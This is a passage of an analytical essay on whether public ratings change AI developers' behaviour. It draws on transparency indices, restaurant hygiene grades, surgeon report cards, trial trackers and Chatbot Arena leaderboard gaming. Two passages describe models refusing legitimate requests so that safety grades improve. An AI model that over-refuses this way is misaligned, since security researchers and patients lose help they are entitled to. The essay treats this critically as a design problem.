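At least part of the 2024 rise in scores was a success. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average developer released new information on 16.6 indicators during the assessment. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise. Writer, for example, disclosed the carbon emissions from training its model, and AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2.

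The companies made these disclosures because the researchers asked for them, but some of the disclosures required very little of them. Several developers gained points by stating that they didn't use outside workers to create training data, which may have been true all along.

It is harder to establish whether a bad score in 2023 shamed companies into improving. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier pair of face recognition studies that were better designed to answer this question. The first found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. About a year later, the second found that all three companies had reduced these gaps considerably. It also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found gaps about as large as the original three had shown in the first study.

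If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The comparison therefore suggests that publishing the first results helped lead the original three companies to improve, although five companies are a very small sample. Those three may also have worked hardest on whatever the first study measured.

The same comparison gives a much weaker result for the Transparency Index. The eight developers in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, but in 2024 they scored only about one point higher than the six newcomers. If the first scores had pushed companies to disclose more, the returning developers should have been further ahead. Perhaps the request to fill in a report mattered more than the earlier score. The comparison can't settle whether the first scores had an effect, because the newcomers had volunteered, could read the indicators in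 advance, and included three developers of open models, who tend to score higher.

Competition and law may have contributed as well. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but companies willing to sign may have been more open to begin with. The index may also influence companies through the law, since Wan and colleagues report that policymakers drew on its first edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act.

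The lower average in 2025 is hard to interpret because the indicators changed, but other evidence suggests that some of the earlier gains didn't last. Seven developers agreed to submit reports in 2025, half as many as in 2024, and one of those that declined said its team was too busy. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its main model. It didn't disclose these figures for its 2025 model, even though it submitted a report and came third overall.

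Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low position but have little reason to aim for the top. If so, a ranking might get the worst performers to improve but have almost no effect on average ones.

### Restaurants, surgeons and clinical trials

All of this concerns what companies disclose, and there is little direct evidence on whether dashboards make AI systems safer. Researchers in other fields have studied public ratings for much longer, using outcomes that are easier to count.

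The most famous case is Los Angeles County, which in January 1998 began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared hospital admissions for foodborne illness there with those elsewhere in California from 1995 to 1999. It found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and admissions fell by 20%. For years, this was among the best evidence that a simple public grade could improve people's health.

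*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. It found no good evidence that the grades had caused the 20% fall. Southern California's largest salmonella outbreak had begun before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so the years before and after grading were not a fair comparison. The same analysis showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

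Anyone who studies the AI dashboards launched in December 2026 could make the same mistake. The dashboards came out after a year with several serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. If 2027 has fewer, the dashboards may be part of the reason, but the number could also have fallen without them.

Ratings can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these two states with the rest of the country, using national Medicare records of elderly heart patients from 1987 to 1994. It found that surgeons and hospitals had started to avoid sicker patients.

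Publishing death rates can tempt surgeons to turn away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of dying and ten with a 15% risk. The expected death rate is 3.3%. Turning away the ten sickest patients would cut it to 2% without making the surgeon any better at surgery. The states adjusted the published rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of risk that don't appear in the records.

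The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that overall, at least in the short run, the cards raised spending and worsened health, especially among sicker patients.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that refuses legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. Like the surgeon, the developer gets a better score by turning away difficult cases, and security researchers or patients with awkward medical questions go without help. A developer could also keep its riskiest model off a dashboard.

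The third case, clinical trial reporting, involves no grades. Clinical trials often go unreported, particularly when the results are disappointing, so doctors may get too favourable a picture of a drug. A group led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford built public websites that list overdue trials and name the organisations responsible. In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018), Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues checked 7,274 trials that were due to report under European rules and found that 49.5% had done so. The rate was 68.1% for companies and 11.0% for universities and other non-commercial sponsors.

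The group launched a similar tracker for the United States in 2018. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials had reported results within the one-year deadline, and 63.8% had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. American law allowed fines for late reporting, but the regulator had not imposed any.

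The trackers are still valuable because anyone can check whether a listed trial is overdue, and because they include organisations that would rather not be listed. A public list of missing system cards or overdue incident reports could work the same way, but it probably won't change companies' behaviour unless a regulator or major customer is willing to act on it.

Restaurant customers could act on a C grade immediately by eating elsewhere, and inspection scores rose. But a higher inspection score matters much less if no fewer people get ill. The surgeons' report cards backfired because surgeons could improve their results by choosing which patients to treat. Disclosure is therefore most likely to help when somebody can act on it, when the published measure closely tracks the harm, and when the easiest way to improve the number is to fix the problem.

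### Gaming a ranking

AI developers can also select favourable results without changing how their products behave. Chatbot Arena is a good example. Its visitors vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. The score measures what people like, not safety, but a high ranking is valuable publicity, as a good safety grade could be.

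Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, or 43 counting those on the site's separate vision ranking. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs.

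Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. Scores always contain some chance variation, because different people vote on different requests. If N versions have the same true quality, the expected best score is higher than the expected score of any one of them:

E[max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

Suppose chance typically moves a score up or down by about 10 points (normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10). If a developer tests ten identical versions and publishes the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 20 points too high.

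Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

Singh and colleagues also looked at who gets Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the votes and requests, which developers can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved very little on other tasks, which suggests that it had mostly learned to do well on this kind of test.

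### The operators' reply

LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also says it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Cohere competes in the ranking that LMArena runs, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

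The operators' strongest objection is about the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain, and their paper inconsistently reports about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

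LMArena also argues that the two scores for the identical model were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error. LMArena's reply about ArenaHard is more convincing. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 items and a model as judge, so doubling a win rate there doesn't mean that the same training would double it among human voters.

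LMArena thinks private testing is good because it lets developers discover which of their models people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that it will lead developers to choose models that suit the ranking. New votes can correct a lucky score but not this kind of selection, because a model chosen for pleasing Arena's voters will keep pleasing them.

### What changed afterwards

LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. The version in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, meets some of the paper's five recommendations:

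| Recommendation | Rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena still gives the results for unreleased models to the developer privately. Once it starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
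| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Models usually have equal chances, but Arena may show new and leading ones more |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This rule is broader than the operators' original promise, which covered only cases where a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. It is also vaguer, because the operators had promised to wait for 2,000 new votes and the current rule gives no number.

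For early releases, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will sell. This is an improvement, because Singh and colleagues had found no guarantee that the ranked version was the one available to the public. But readers still can't see whether a developer tested one version or 27.

### Designs that make gaming less worthwhile

The simplest remedy for selective publication is to register each test before it starts. The dashboard would give the test a public number and keep the entry even if the developer later withdrew the model. The dashboard might then read "27 versions tested, one result published". Clinical trial registers exist partly because a missing result is much easier to notice when there is a record of the trial.

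A dashboard could also ignore all scores from before a model's release and retest the public version on new items. This would remove the benefit of a lucky result and make it harder to train a model for the test, provided that the developer hadn't already seen the new items. The Systemic Risk Index is vulnerable to such training because its rewritten items are also public, so future models could learn them. Emmerson and colleagues would have to write new items for each edition.

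To avoid the surgeons' problem, the grade has to count responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Artificial Analysis's combined score does this, but the Systemic Risk Index doesn't, so a developer can raise its cyber grade by making its models refuse more requests of all kinds. A separate, equally prominent grade for helpfulness would make that strategy less attractive without combining two qualities in one number.

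Dashboards can also make small gains less valuable by showing ties. The two identical models in Singh and colleagues' experiment had overlapping margins of error. If the ranking had shown them and the four models between them as tied, nobody would have had a reason to test again in the hope of moving up. Letter grades don't remove this incentive, because a developer just below a boundary can still get a better letter by gaining a fraction of a point.

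Finally, companies shouldn't be able to avoid a bad result by declining to take part. Wan and colleagues used public information to score six developers that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI. But Microsoft and Nvidia also declined, and neither has a score in the 2025 edition. Adding a row for each, marked "declined to take part", would at least show readers that they are missing.

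Strict rules have a drawback when a dashboard depends on developers' cooperation. If every early experiment became public, some companies would stop submitting unreleased models, and outsiders might learn about problems later. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing, and propose limiting it and publishing the scores instead of banning it. The problem is much smaller for models already on sale, since a tester can usually buy access like any other customer.
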